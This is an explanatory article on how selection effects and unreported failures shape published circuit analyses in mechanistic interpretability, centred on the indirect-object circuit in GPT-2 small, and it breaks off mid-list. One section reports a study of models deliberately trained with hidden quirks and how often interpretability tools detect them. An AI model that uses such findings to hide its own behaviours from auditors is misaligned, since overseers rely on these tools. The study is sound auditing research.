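# Selection effects and unreported failures in published circuit analyses

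## What a circuit analysis is and where selection can enter

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Nobody writes the procedure the network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and researchers then have to work out what procedure those numbers implement. In a circuit analysis, a researcher picks out a small part of the network and explains how that part produces one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right person's name.

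Published circuit analyses are much of the reason to think people could understand language models in detail. How strongly they support that hope depends partly on how they were selected. Researchers may choose behaviours that look easy to explain, and they may publish only the attempts that worked. Either habit would produce a selection effect, meaning that the published cases differ from the full set of cases we want to know about because of how they were selected.

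### Language models, circuits and interventions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most current models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer holds a long list of numbers that at first represents only that token, and a stack of layers then revises the list. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the revised list as the sum of the old list, the output of an attention layer and the output of an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between positions. It has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head gives weights to the current and earlier positions and brings over information from those with high weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron)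 layer passes the list at each position separately through artificial neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many circuit researchers have studied, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Every component adds its output to the same running sum, so a head in a late layer can directly use the output of a head in an early one. As a result, the connections far outnumber the components. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) put the number of connections at 32,000 in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

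A circuit is a subgraph of these components and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a given behaviour. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small favours "Mary", the indirect object, over "John". The paper attributes most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads.

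Researchers intervene on components to find out which ones matter. In ablation, they replace a component's output with something uninformative and observe what changes. The crudest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, perhaps because later components rely on an earlier component's usual output as a kind of constant. They instead used the component's average output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammatical information.

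Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the model into another. Conmy and colleagues give an example in which GPT-2 small continues the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt whose starting year ends in 01, which does not bias it toward numbers above 17, and stores its internal values. The researcher then reruns the original prompt, replacing one component's output with the stored one. If the bias toward later years shrinks, that component carried information the behaviour depends on. The researcher can also copy values from the original run into the altered one and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

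Circuit analyses can also use units other than heads and MLP layers. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (roughly, properties of the text) than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Some newer work therefore traces circuits through the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rewrite internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Other newer work traces them through a replacement model, a more interpretable approximation of the original.

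### From a behaviour to a published circuit

A study begins with the choice of a behaviour, and researchers have good practical reasons to choose one that is easy to analyse. Conmy and colleagues note that a clearly defined behaviour gives a circuit that is easier to interpret than the mixture behind a vague one. Rai and colleagues advise newcomers to pick something the model does with high accuracy, since poor performance may mean that no definite mechanism exists. This advice is sensible, but it excludes behaviours the model performs only moderately well. Wang and colleagues say they chose their task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". Critics call the tendency to study what is tractable "streetlight interpretability", after the person who searches for lost keys only where there is light.

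Researchers also choose which model to study, and they have often chosen small ones. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) notes that the setting of circuit research often differs from that of current models, but reports that analyses of small models can still apply at larger scale. If this holds widely, using a small model limits the findings less, but selection can still enter through the choice of behaviour.

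Researchers next choose the prompts and a metric, a number that measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. On these sentences, GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. A metric that compares the two names leaves out what the model does with the other half of its probability, so an explanation can score well without covering that half.

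Readers of a finished paper may not be able to tell that its prompts were selected. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to rerun the code behind 30 pieces of interpretability research. One was an AI agent's replication of a circuit for acronyms. Its code computed a key correlation on only the first 20 examples, which the write-up did not mention and the human assessor missed. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72 rather than 0.66, so the undisclosed selection had made the result look slightly worse.

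The researcher then looks for the subgraph. This means deciding what counts as a component, which parts of the model to leave alone, what to substitute during ablation and how small an effect to ignore. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads. They had found that GPT-2 small could still do the task after losing any one MLP layer other than the first, but not after losing all the later ones together, and they left the role of the MLPs to future work. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. Working backwards from the output, it replaces each connection with its value on an altered prompt and deletes the connection if the model's predictions shift by less than a threshold. For the war-dates behaviour it kept 68 of the 32,000 connections. The user sets the threshold and supplies the altered prompts, and the result can depend heavily on both.

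Conmy and colleagues report that researchers repeat the whole procedure with slightly different data or a different level of detail until the explanation satisfies them. This is a normal way to explore, but it means that an analysis tends to end when the circuit makes sense to the researcher, who seldom publishes the abandoned versions alongside the final one.

Circuit discovery produces a diagram of parts but does not explain what they do. To explain them, the researcher looks at where each head attends and which tokens it promotes, guesses at a function, designs an experiment to test the guess, and usually has to guess again. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, note that papers rarely describe this process and present only the final description. They name two exceptions, including an account of work on induction,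 in which a model continues a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. A reader of the typical paper cannot tell how many guesses the researcher tried, even though an explanation that fits a few prompts deserves less confidence if it came after many failed guesses.

Labels can also be too general. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested a head in the model Pythia-160M that an earlier study of the Mary-and-John task had described as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. Over 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. It may still behave as described on some of the task's prompts, but the label suggests that it does so more generally.

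Researchers then validate the circuit, usually against three criteria that Wang and colleagues formulated. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Researchers measure it by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing scores. Completeness is whether the circuit includes every component that matters to the task. To test it, they knock out the same components in the circuit and in the full model and check whether the two still behave alike. If the full model performs better, it has backup components that the circuit lacks. Minimality is whether the task needs every component in the circuit, which they test by removing components from the circuit and looking for a drop in its score.

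These tests differ in difficulty, and a researcher can choose which to run and which to put in the abstract. Faithfulness alone is a weak test because a large enough subgraph will pass it, since the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed the hardest of their own tests, so selection at this step is possible but not certain.

Selection also enters when researchers simplify a circuit for publication. Anthropic's method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), produces an attribution graph, which shows the features, and the influences between them, that led a replacement model to one output on one prompt. The full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%, but hundreds of nodes may remain. A researcher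 then groups related features by hand and draws a diagram with a few boxes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call such diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications" in the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They fix the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which helps prevent them from adjusting the diagram to fit the results. Automation may further reduce the hand-picking. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model does the grouping. It recovered the expected intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capital cities, but that step was well known in advance, so the result is probably weak evidence about harder cases.

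Finally, someone decides whether to publish. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic's interpretability team shared minor points that it was "unlikely to ever write a paper about". Few groups have such an outlet. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, say that critiques, replications and negative results (reports that an explanation failed or that a predicted structure was not there) are scattered across blog posts, chat servers and private messages, and that collecting them brings researchers little prestige or career benefit. A typical example, which someone who read only conference papers would miss, is *Gemma2 Lists* (2024), a write-up on a personal website about a small Google model. It reports initial progress but says that "a concrete mechanism remains elusive".

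### Easy cases, best examples and missing failures

Lan and colleagues define cherry-picking as showing results only on favourable tasks or hand-picked examples. This definition groups together practices that have quite different consequences for a reader.

Openly choosing an easy case is the least harmful form of selection. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives four reasons for returning to the Mary-and-John task: the answer is a single token, success is easy to score, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and there is earlier work to compare with. Readers therefore know the case is an easy one and can decline to generalise from it.

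Selection can enter when an author shows only the best examples from a larger set of attempts. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge doing this, calling their case studies success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Without an estimate of successes relative to attempts, readers can infer almost nothing from good examples about how often the method works.

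Unreported failures damage inference the most, because readers lack the information to correct for them. Ten published circuits could come from ten attempts or fifty, and the papers would read the same. This can happen without any author misleading anyone. A student who gives up on a behaviour after two months and moves to a more promising one has made a reasonable decision, but after many such decisions, readers can't tell from the published record how many analyses were attempted.

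How much damage selection does depends on the claim. Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as existence proofs, evidence that a certain mechanism operates in a certain context, and one good case is enough for that. But selection does weaken claims about how often circuit analysis succeeds or how much of a model it could explain.

### Evidence about attempts that nobody wrote up

Researchers can't count unpublished failures directly, so they have to infer them from other evidence. Psychologists did this by repeating published experiments. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), a large collaboration reported in 2015 that 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before gathering data, provided another clue, because preregistered studies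 find smaller effects and more null results than others. Circuit researchers can preregister too. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), which studies the language model Mamba-2, fixed its interventions and main predictions in advance and marked later analyses as additions. When it repeated 102 experimental conditions on a second body of text, 32 of them concerned a pattern that turned out to be specific to the first, and the paper reports demoting it.

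For most circuit work, the evidence is less systematic. Limitations sections list gaps the authors knew about, but authors decide how much to include. Stated success rates are more useful, but they depend on what the authors counted as success, and a criterion such as "satisfying insight" is a judgement. Authors sometimes say more in later comments than in the paper. Variengien, who co-wrote the Mary-and-John study, said in an online discussion of further tests that many more paths through the model matter than the team had a good way to describe succinctly. Retrospectives, in which researchers explain why they changed direction, can cover years of unpublished effort, but people who have left a line of work may judge it more harshly than those who stayed.

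Replications and audits are the best check on a particular claim because they come from outside the original team, but they still need careful reading. Over 90% of the 30 projects that Bai and colleagues examined had at least one reproducibility failure. However, AI agents produced 20 of the 30, and many of the failures were missing software packages or errors in loading a model, which are evidence of poor code maintenance more than of whether a circuit is real. Conflicting studies can be more informative. According to Lan and colleagues, two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network, and a third found that both were partly right and that their experiments were not comparable.

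## Which behaviours and models have published circuits

Critics were already saying that interpretability researchers study easy cases before most of the circuits now in the literature were published. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks and called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They found that many authors showcase a few highly successful applications of a method, often in toy models (small networks trained for study). They cited a dozen works in which a method did well on only a fraction of examples. Their survey covers image classifiers as well as language models, and much besides circuits, so it can't establish how reliable any particular circuit is.

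They described two harms: readers overestimate the methods, and easy tests steer the field toward methods that can explain only simple processes. For example, a method that ties each feature to a single neuron is less general than one that allows combinations of neurons, but the two will look equally good if researchers test them only on features represented by single neurons.

### The case against easy tasks

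Rai and colleagues note that critics apply the "streetlight" label to circuit studies in particular, because most of these studies explain a simple behaviour and have no practical application.

Anyone can write down a procedure for the Mary-and-John task: find the two names, discard the one that occurs twice, and give the other. A researcher studying how a model does this task therefore already has a good idea of what to look for. But engineers mostly use neural networks for problems where nobody can write down the procedure, and there the researcher would not have this head start. Success on tasks with obvious solutions may make arbitrary behaviours seem easier to explain than they are.

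The other argument is that task selection resembles p-hacking, the practice of running many statistical analyses and reporting whichever one is significant. A researcher who looks at several behaviours and writes up only the one with a clean circuit would be doing much the same thing.

The published record provides a partial test of these arguments. If the critics are right, published circuits should cluster around short, easily scored behaviours in small models. The p-hacking worry is harder to check, but it would be more serious if authors gave no reasons for their choice of task.

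### A count of published circuits

The survey by Rai and colleagues, which first appeared in July 2024, includes a table of circuits reported in papers from 2021 to 2024.

| Behaviour | What the model has to do | Model | Reported circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text | Two-layer toy model; GPT-2 small | 2 attention heads |
| Indirect object | Give the name that has occurred only once | GPT-2 small | 26 attention heads |
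| Docstring | Give the next argument name in a description of a Python function | Four-layer toy model | Not stated in the table |
| Greater-than | Complete a year with a number above the starting year | GPT-2 small | 8 attention heads, 4 MLP layers |
| Gender bias | Follow a profession with the stereotypical pronoun | GPT-2 small | 21 attention heads and MLP layers |
| Subject-verb agreement | Choose "are" or "is" to match an earlier noun | Pythia-70M | Fewer than 100 sparse autoencoder features |
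| Arithmetic | Add, subtract, multiply or divide small numbers | Llama3-8B | 6 to 20 attention heads per operation, all MLP layers |

The table has seven behaviours, counting each row as one and the four arithmetic operations together. Three require the model to pick out something from earlier in the prompt (induction, indirect object and docstring). Two involve numbers, one involves a rule of grammar, and one involves a social stereotype. Each requires the model to produce only a single word, number or fragment of a word, and a person can quickly tell whether it is the expected one.

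Induction appears with two models, so there are eight pairings of a behaviour with a model. Four involve GPT-2 small, two involve toy models, and Pythia-70M and Llama3-8B have one each. Seven of the eight therefore involve a model no larger than GPT-2 small, which has roughly 120 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The exception, Llama3-8B, has 8 billion.

Rai and colleagues warn that their list is incomplete. Their text also describes studies of how models recall facts, how a small transformer finds paths through a tree, and how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Adding these to the table would show a wider range of behaviours. It would probably have less effect on the distribution of model sizes, since the survey reports that most studies still investigate smaller models.

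No row in the table covers longer outputs, such as writing a paragraph or carrying out an instruction over several steps. In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) likewise observe that much mechanistic work on large language models examines the prediction of one next token, whereas people use these models to generate many tokens in a row.

More recent papers often return to the same material. Six from 2026, all on circuits or closely related methods, include the Mary-and-John task and some version of GPT-2:

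- *IBCircuit* (2026) uses GPT-2 with the Mary-and-John and greater-than tasks.
- *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses GPT-2 small with the same two tasks and a harder version of the first, which has longer prompts and distracting clauses.
- *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses GPT-2 small with the Mary-and-John task alone.
- *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes four tasks common in earlier work, including the addition of round numbers, and runs them on three models, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters.
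- *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction and entity tracking, on GPT-2 small and two newer models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.
- *Beyond Patching* (2026) takes eleven existing benchmark tasks, each in a GPT-2 and a Pythia version, and writes several paraphrases of every prompt.

Six papers are too few to estimate what share of the literature looks like this, and some recent work differs, such as the Mamba-2 study described earlier and Anthropic's tracing of a commercial Claude model. But the list suggests that researchers have expanded the size of the models they study more than the range of behaviours. Two of the six papers study models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, both using tasks that researchers had already studied. The list also shows why the number of circuit papers is a poor guide to the number of explained behaviours, since ten papers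 on the Mary-and-John task would cover only one behaviour.

Any count of behaviours with published circuits depends on what counts as one behaviour, which is partly up to the researcher. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, when the search kept the top 5% of connections, a circuit found on an even mixture of two tasks was faithful to both, but a circuit found on either task alone was not faithful to both. A researcher who started with the mixture might therefore have reported one circuit, while one who studied the tasks separately might have reported two.

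### The reasons authors give

Authors are fairly open about choosing tasks for convenience. Conmy and colleagues, for example, recommend clearly defined behaviours because they are easier to interpret. They study individual tasks because they considered it "currently intractable" to work out what a language model does on every input in its training distribution, as researchers had done for some small models. They tested their search algorithm, ACDC, on induction and on five behaviours that already had a complete circuit. They needed existing circuits to measure how much of each one the algorithm recovered.

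*IBCircuit* also states that it "intentionally" used two previously studied tasks to allow a fair comparison with earlier methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* had a less common requirement, which was a task the model sometimes gets wrong. GPT-2 small gave the right name on 79.7% of that paper's prompts.

This openness answers part of the p-hacking worry. Researchers who test a method on existing tasks also have less room to search for a behaviour that gives flattering results, because earlier researchers chose the tasks. The worry remains for papers that introduce a new behaviour, since researchers can explain why they chose a task without reporting how many others they tried first.

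### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks in one benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) designed *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, to include both well-studied and little-studied tasks. Running the same methods on both can show whether results on familiar tasks make the methods look better than they are. They chose the Mary-and-John task and arithmetic because researchers had studied both extensively. For the little-studied tasks, they chose multiple-choice question answering, for which they cite a few earlier studies, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions. Their multiple-choice questions are deliberately trivial. Each prompt states the colour of an object, asks for the colour and offers four options. They describe their work on ARC as the first causal investigation of how language models perform the task.

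Accuracy scores from the four language models tested show how the choice of model constrains the choice of behaviour. GPT-2 small scored 92% on the Mary-and-John task, but only 6% on the multiple-choice questions and 3% on ARC. In arithmetic, it scored 10% on subtraction and 0% on addition. Researchers generally want a model that can do the task they are explaining, so choosing GPT-2 small rules out three of the four tasks.

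The first half of the benchmark tests how well a method locates a circuit. The method ranks the model's connections by importance, and the benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, the top 0.2% and so on up to the whole model. At each size it measures faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference between the logit of the correct answer to the original prompt and the logit of the correct answer to an altered prompt. C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The value of f is 1 when the circuit reproduces the model's preference between the answers, and 0 when it does no better than the fully ablated model. The error score is the distance between f and 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so 0 is perfect.

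Llama-3.1 8B is the only model with scores on every task, which makes it the fairest basis for comparison:

| Task | Earlier study | Prompts in the dataset | Model's accuracy | Lowest error of any method | Error of random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | Extensive | 40,000 | 71% | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | Extensive | About 75,000 | 96% (addition), 88% (subtraction) | 0.00 | 0.75 |
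| Multiple choice | Little | 260 | 92% | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| ARC, easy questions | None | 5,000 | 93% | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| ARC, hard questions | None | 2,500 | 79% | 0.18 | 0.74 |

The methods did better on the familiar tasks, as the critics would expect. The model's accuracy doesn't explain the gap, since Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions and the easy ARC questions than on the Mary-and-John prompts. Yet even on the hard science questions, which were unfamiliar, the best circuits came much closer to the full model than random ones did. The gap also varies by model. It was small for Gemma-2 2B, where the lowest error was 0.03 on the Mary-and-John task and 0.04 on the easy ARC questions.

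The benchmark has only two tasks on each side of the comparison, so it can't show what causes the gap where it does appear. Researchers may have tuned their methods to the familiar tasks over several years, a danger Mueller and colleagues raise. The familiar tasks may also be easier, and may have become familiar for that reason. Another possible cause is that the multiple-choice dataset is far smaller. Either tuning or easiness would make scores on the Mary-and-John task too optimistic as a guide to how circuit methods would do on an arbitrary behaviour.

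The other half of the benchmark gave nearly the opposite result. Here the researcher proposes an intermediate quantity that the model might compute, and the method has to find where the model stores it. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues proposed the carried one. In 17 + 25, the units add up to more than 9, so a one carries over and the answer is 42, while in 30 + 47 nothing carries. If a method has found the carry, copying its value from the model's run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that change the output, or leave it the same, as predicted.

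The methods did badly on arithmetic, a familiar task. The best result at any layer was 65% for Llama-3.1 and 44% for Gemma-2, and Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance. For the multiple-choice questions, the proposed quantity was the position of the right answer among the four options. The best results were 91% for Llama-3.1, 93% for Gemma-2 and 100% for Qwen-2.5. On the easy ARC questions, they were 84% for Llama-3.1 and 88% for Gemma-2. The methods therefore found a stage of a nearly unstudied task more readily than one in arithmetic, despite the years of attention arithmetic has received. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the position of an answer may just be simpler to represent than a carry.

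For Llama-3.1, the methods located circuits that reproduced the model's arithmetic with an error that rounds to zero, but nobody could show that the model carries the one. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may not do so at all, or that it may represent the carry in a form their methods can't detect. A circuit can therefore score almost perfectly on faithfulness while the obvious guess about its algorithm remains unconfirmed. The count above includes both circuits whose mechanisms are well explained and circuits that have only been well located.

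### The same behaviour in different test models

Whereas *MIB* mainly varied the task, *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) held the behaviour fixed and varied how the model had acquired it. In AI safety research, a model organism is a model deliberately trained to have an odd or undesirable behaviour so that researchers can test whether interpretability tools detect it. The tools had done well in earlier tests of this kind, but Szablewski and colleagues suspected that the usual way of planting the behaviour made it unrealistically easy to find.

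In one study, researchers trained 61 models from two base models of about a billion parameters each. Every model had one of three harmless quirks: it treated false facts about baking cakes as true, favoured Italian food, or brought up submarines in military contexts. The researchers used seven methods to train in the quirks. Six were variations on the common approach of training a finished model further on material about the quirk. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, mixed the quirk into the data for one of the original training stages, so that the model acquired it along with everything else. The researchers also trained 96 "student" models, which learned a quirk by imitating the outputs of another model that had it.

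Stronger quirks are easier to spot, so the team adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then applied four tools that read or alter a model's internal activity. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

Ease of detection still varied widely. With activation oracles, an AI investigator that did not know the quirk identified it 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in the students. Models with the more realistic training averaged 10.8%, and they ranked last or second to last in nearly every comparison that used oracles or steering (adding a vector to the model's activity and observing how its output changes). There were few other consistent patterns. The training method that produced the most transparent model for one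 quirk often did not for another, and diluting the training material with unrelated text made some quirks harder to find and others easier. Chance in the training runs seems unlikely to explain this, because reshuffling the data made little difference, although the team could check this only for the cake quirk.

The study does not test circuit analyses, so its percentages should not be applied to them. The behaviours in most published circuits came from ordinary training and were not planted by a researcher, so the distortion that Szablewski and colleagues found may not arise. But their result undermines the natural assumption that two models that behave alike will be about equally easy to interpret. If this assumption fails for quirks about cake and submarines, a clean circuit in one small model is weak evidence that the same behaviour would yield a clean circuit in a model trained differently.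 This doubt seems to apply most to the toy models in the table, which researchers trained for the purpose.

### What easy cases are good for

There is a good case for studying simple tasks because, if they are simple enough, researchers can check whether a method has found the right circuit. Interpretability researchers rarely know the right answer, so on a realistic behaviour they may not notice when a method returns a plausible but wrong circuit. Much of the evidence for this argument comes from the same papers.

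Conmy and colleagues tested the ACDC algorithm on two tiny transformers that a tool called tracr had compiled from known programs, so they could compare its results with the true circuits. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced internal values with values from altered prompts, but it recovered the circuits perfectly at every threshold when it replaced them with zeros. They could learn that the choice of replacement determined whether the algorithm worked only because they already knew the true circuits.

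Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform the Mary-and-John task with a circuit they had specified in advance. They then scored each circuit-finding method on how well it separated the connections inside that circuit from those outside it. A perfect score is 1, and random rankings scored 0.44. The most exact method, which patches each connection individually, scored only 0.28. The same method had produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, so it would have looked like the best choice if the team had tested only that model. It may have scored badly on the trained model because its long running time forced the team to use fewer examples.

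Familiar tasks also let researchers ask new questions. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* could study why GPT-2 small picks the wrong name because others had already described how it picks the right one. *Certified Circuits* could make the task harder in a controlled way and test whether the circuits it found still worked. Orgad and colleagues want the field to produce more practical results, but they still regard simplified settings as valuable testbeds and exploratory circuit work as necessary.

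Defenders of studying simple behaviours often compare it with biology, where researchers learned much about heredity from fruit flies before they could study it directly in people. The comparison works to the extent that simple and complicated behaviours share parts. Rai and colleagues report some evidence that they do, such as induction heads appearing in the circuits for several tasks. They also report evidence against it, since two networks trained on the same arithmetic problem from different random starting points developed qualitatively different circuits.

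Even people who object to toy tasks tend to accept much of this defence. Räuker and colleagues grant that showcase examples can illustrate a method and yield specific insights, and that researchers had made some progress with small models, simple tasks and meticulous effort. Other critics have called several of the best-known analyses thorough. They disagree with the defenders mostly about what to infer from such work. Researchers can find out whether a method works at all by testing it on a task chosen because its answer is easy to check, but the result is poor evidence of how often the method works. Biologists did not assume that what they saw in flies held for other animals until they had checked, and the equivalent check for circuits is to try behaviours that nobody picked for their simplicity. The science questions in *MIB* are a modest start, and Räuker and colleagues would go further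 by having researchers draw tasks at random.

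## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the Mary-and-John task indirect object identification. Their circuit for it is a good case for studying selection because they wrote at length about its limits and other researchers have re-examined it many times. Neel Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, described it as perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model.

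### How the circuit finds the right name

The obvious way to complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is to discard the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found attention heads corresponding to each step of this procedure. They sorted the 26 heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
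| Previous token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to attend to the word after the first "John", and pass on the position |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
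| Negative name mover | 2 | At the final "to", lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do the name movers' job if a researcher removes the name movers |

The team worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's effect only along chosen routes. This distinguishes heads that act directly on the output from those that act through other heads. Three heads directly raised the score of "Mary" relative to "John", and on average they gave 0.59 of their attention to the right name. To check whether these heads copy names in general, the team calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

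The next step was to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". When the team patched the four S-inhibition heads, the name movers' attention shifted back towards the first "John". These heads turned out to carry two kinds of information, namely which name is repeated and where it first occurred. The team separated them by patching in outputs from sentences in which one or both were different. The logit difference, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", then came out at roughly

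2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

Here P is 1 if the position information is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the name information is unchanged, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 if it is reversed. The formula's average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. When both kinds of information were reversed, the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

This is strong evidence. The procedure anyone could have written down in advance refers only to names, but the evidence shows that the model relies more on position. A summary can easily lose this detail. In GPT-5's description of the circuit, which Haklay and colleagues reproduce, the S-inhibition heads lower the repeated name's score at the output. In fact, they mainly redirect the name movers' attention. The description also wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

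### Backup and negative heads

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had changed their behaviour and made up for the loss. The team suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, might be the cause, but did not test this.

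The backup heads are a problem for ablation in general. A researcher who relied only on the 5% drop would conclude that the name movers barely matter, even though they are the main heads pushing the output towards the right name in the intact model.

The eight backup heads are also a mixed group. Only four closely resemble the name movers, while two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John". The team kept these eight because their effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off it described as arbitrary, so the size of the circuit depends partly on that choice. Wang and colleagues count 28 heads in the abstract on the website of ICLR, where they presented the work.

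The two negative heads are odder because they reliably push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge its predictions, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The intact model's average logit difference is 3.56. Ablating everything outside the circuit changes this average by 0.46, and the team reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

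*Interpretability in the Wild* also tests a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and the less clear-cut members of other classes. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. It scored better on faithfulness than the 26-head circuit, so a team that reported only this measure could have published the smaller circuit instead.

Completeness is where the larger circuit should have an advantage. For every set of heads K in the circuit, the team wanted this gap to be small:

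|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference, C is the circuit and M is the full model. A circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million sets of heads that could be removed, so the team tested a sample. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the gaps were small for the 26-head circuit and much larger for the 13-head one. They then searched for the worst case by adding heads to a set one at a time, choosing those that widened the gap. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). The worst gaps for the 13-head circuit were about as large.

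A gap of 3.09 is nearly as large as the difference between a model that does the task normally and one with no preference between the names. The full model presumably has ways of reaching the answer that the circuit leaves out. The sets that produced this gap mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what the sets had in common.

The circuit passed the minimality test, but this test is easier to pass than the completeness test. A researcher can show that a head is needed by finding one set of other heads whose removal makes it matter, whereas a single counterexample is enough to show that a circuit is incomplete. For every head, the team found a set for which removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its normal value. For two of the backup heads, they had to remove all the other name movers and the negative heads first, and removing the head being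 tested then lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

Variengien later ran a stricter test, which keeps only the paths between heads that are part of the explanation. The circuit retained about half of the logit difference, though this varied a lot between prompts. Variengien concluded that the explanation was not as good as it had seemed from the 87% figure, but did not think the result seriously undermined the paper's claims.

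### The choice of task and the unexplained parts

Shortly before the paper appeared, Redwood Research published *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2*, asking the public to suggest more behaviours of this kind and giving the name task and acronym completion as examples. The team called its own work "streetlight interpretability" and said it had picked tasks it expected to be able to interpret. The paper doesn't give the number of other behaviours the team tried.

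The prompts were also narrow. Wang and colleagues drew names from a list of 100 English first names, and took places and objects from a list of 20 common words, all one token long. All 15 templates introduce two people, mention one of them again, and end just before the other's name. The circuit describes what GPT-2 small does with sentences of this form. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model handles pronouns or longer passages the same way.

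The team did test one variation, repeating the right name, which should cause errors if the circuit works by detecting repetition. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The prediction succeeded, though the team conceded that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their account does not explain.

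Several parts of the mechanism remained unexplained:

- The team did not know what makes the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.
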